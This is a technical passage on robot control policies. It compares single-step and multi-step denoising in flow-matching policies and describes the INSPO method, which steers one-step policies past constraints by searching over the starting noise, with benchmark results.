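Another way to save time is to take fewer denoising steps. *When One Step Is Enough* (Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues, 2026) compared a single step with the usual 4 to 10 in six language-conditioned flow-matching policies and a smaller baseline. In 23 of 36 comparisons in simulation, performance was equal to within 3 percentage points or an equally narrow margin on another measure. Several steps were better in 4, one step was better in 2, and 7 were inconclusive. In 4,800 runs on a real arm, neither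 setting had a consistent advantage. One step made the policies 1.6 to 4.8 times faster.

The exceptions were mostly smaller models on long tasks. FLOWER, which has under a billion parameters, fell from 72% to 59% on the long tasks of a benchmark with altered scenes. More training closed a similar gap on the unaltered tasks.

The flow-matching formula suggests what a single step does. At the start the network sees only noise $\epsilon$, which contains no information about the recorded chunk $A$. Its best prediction of the velocity $A - \epsilon$ is therefore $\mathbb{E}[A \mid O] - \epsilon$, and one full step gives

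$$\epsilon + \big(\mathbb{E}[A \mid O] - \epsilon\big) = \mathbb{E}[A \mid O]$$

The noise cancels, and the policy returns the average action, exactly as regression would. This does little harm in most robot tasks if, as Pan and colleagues found, a policy rarely produces two distinct actions for the same scene.

Using one step reduces variety. Sujit and colleagues also trained the policies on a task with 24 possible routes between posts. With one step, the large policy π0.5 completed the task by 8 routes instead of 19, and three other models used a single route while succeeding at least 99.5% of the time. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants the task done, but it removes most of the choices for steering the robot onto a particular route.

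With a single step, gradient guidance can also do very little, because it would have to act on pure noise and no later step could correct the result. *One Trajectory, Two Requirements* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why a flow-matching policy may need many steps, accuracy and stability. Steps that are too large can make the policy unstable by amplifying errors that the flow should shrink.

A guide can make the second requirement stricter. If a guide of width $w$ acts at constant full strength and we ignore the policy's own velocity, a step of length $\delta$ multiplies the remaining distance to the goal by $1 - \delta/w^2$. With $w = 0.5$ and ten steps, the factor is 0.6 per step, so the action approaches the goal. With one step, the factor is $-3$, so the action overshoots and lands three times as far from the goal as it started. A policy that works well in one step may therefore need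 many more when guided.

### Searching the noise of a one-step policy

Chen and colleagues steer one-step policies by choosing the starting noise. They use a Drifting model, which learns to turn different noise samples into different actions in a single pass. The method would probably not work on an ordinary flow-matching policy cut down to one step, because the starting noise nearly cancels out of the resulting action.

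Their method, INSPO, searches for a noise $x$ that minimises

$$\sum_j \max\big(\lambda_j c_j,\,0\big) + \lambda_{\text{reg}}\left(\frac{\|x\|^2}{n} - 1\right)^2$$

Each $c_j$ is positive when the resulting movement breaks constraint $j$, $n$ is the number of entries in $x$, and the $\lambda$s are weights. The second term keeps the noise at a normal length, since Gaussian noise with many entries almost always has a length close to $\sqrt{n}$. At each decision the algorithm does the following:

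1. Start from 8 to 32 noises, half of them kept from the previous decision.
2. Turn each into an action chunk, predict the movement and follow the gradient back to the noise.
3. After a minimum number of rounds, stop once at least one chunk meets every constraint over the part that the robot will execute.
4. Among the valid chunks, execute the one whose noise has moved least from its original value.

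Each gradient passes through the policy's network only once, which makes the search fast enough to repeat while the robot moves. Chen and colleagues tested the search on Push-T in 50 layouts, each with two forbidden regions. The score measures how well the block covers its target, but any run with a violation scores zero. The guided-diffusion rows use the best guidance strength.

| Method | Score | Runs with a violation | Time per decision |
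|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered one-step policy | 15.1 | 76% | 0.01 s |
| Best of 32 chunks | 28.8 | 54% | 0.01 s |
| Correcting the finished chunk | 46.6 | 28% | 0.01 s |
| Guided diffusion, 10 steps | 64.3 | 6% | 0.09 s |
| Guided diffusion, 100 steps | 65.7 | 2% | 0.89 s |
| INSPO, 32 noises | 69.3 | 0% | 0.03 s |

The difference between 0% and 2% is a single run, so INSPO's clear advantage over careful guidance is that it is about 30 times faster. On household tasks with a moving obstacle, INSPO with a one-step version of the language-conditioned π0.5 succeeded in 80% to 86% of runs, while gradient guidance on the ordinary π0.5 succeeded in 50% to 60%. INSPO saved less time on these tasks, averaging 0.43 to 0.48 seconds per decision against about 0.57 for gradient guidance, and its time varied widely between decisions. INSPO also needs a policy trained to work in one step, so it cannot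 steer an existing diffusion policy without changes.

INSPO checks the constraints on the planned movement, but a controller never follows a plan perfectly, so the robot can still violate them. In ten trials on a real arm, the robot steered by INSPO lifted a block past an obstacle eight times and hit the obstacle twice. The unsteered policy hit it eight times. Chen and colleagues note that the robot needs a separate fail-safe when no starting noise leads to an allowed movement.
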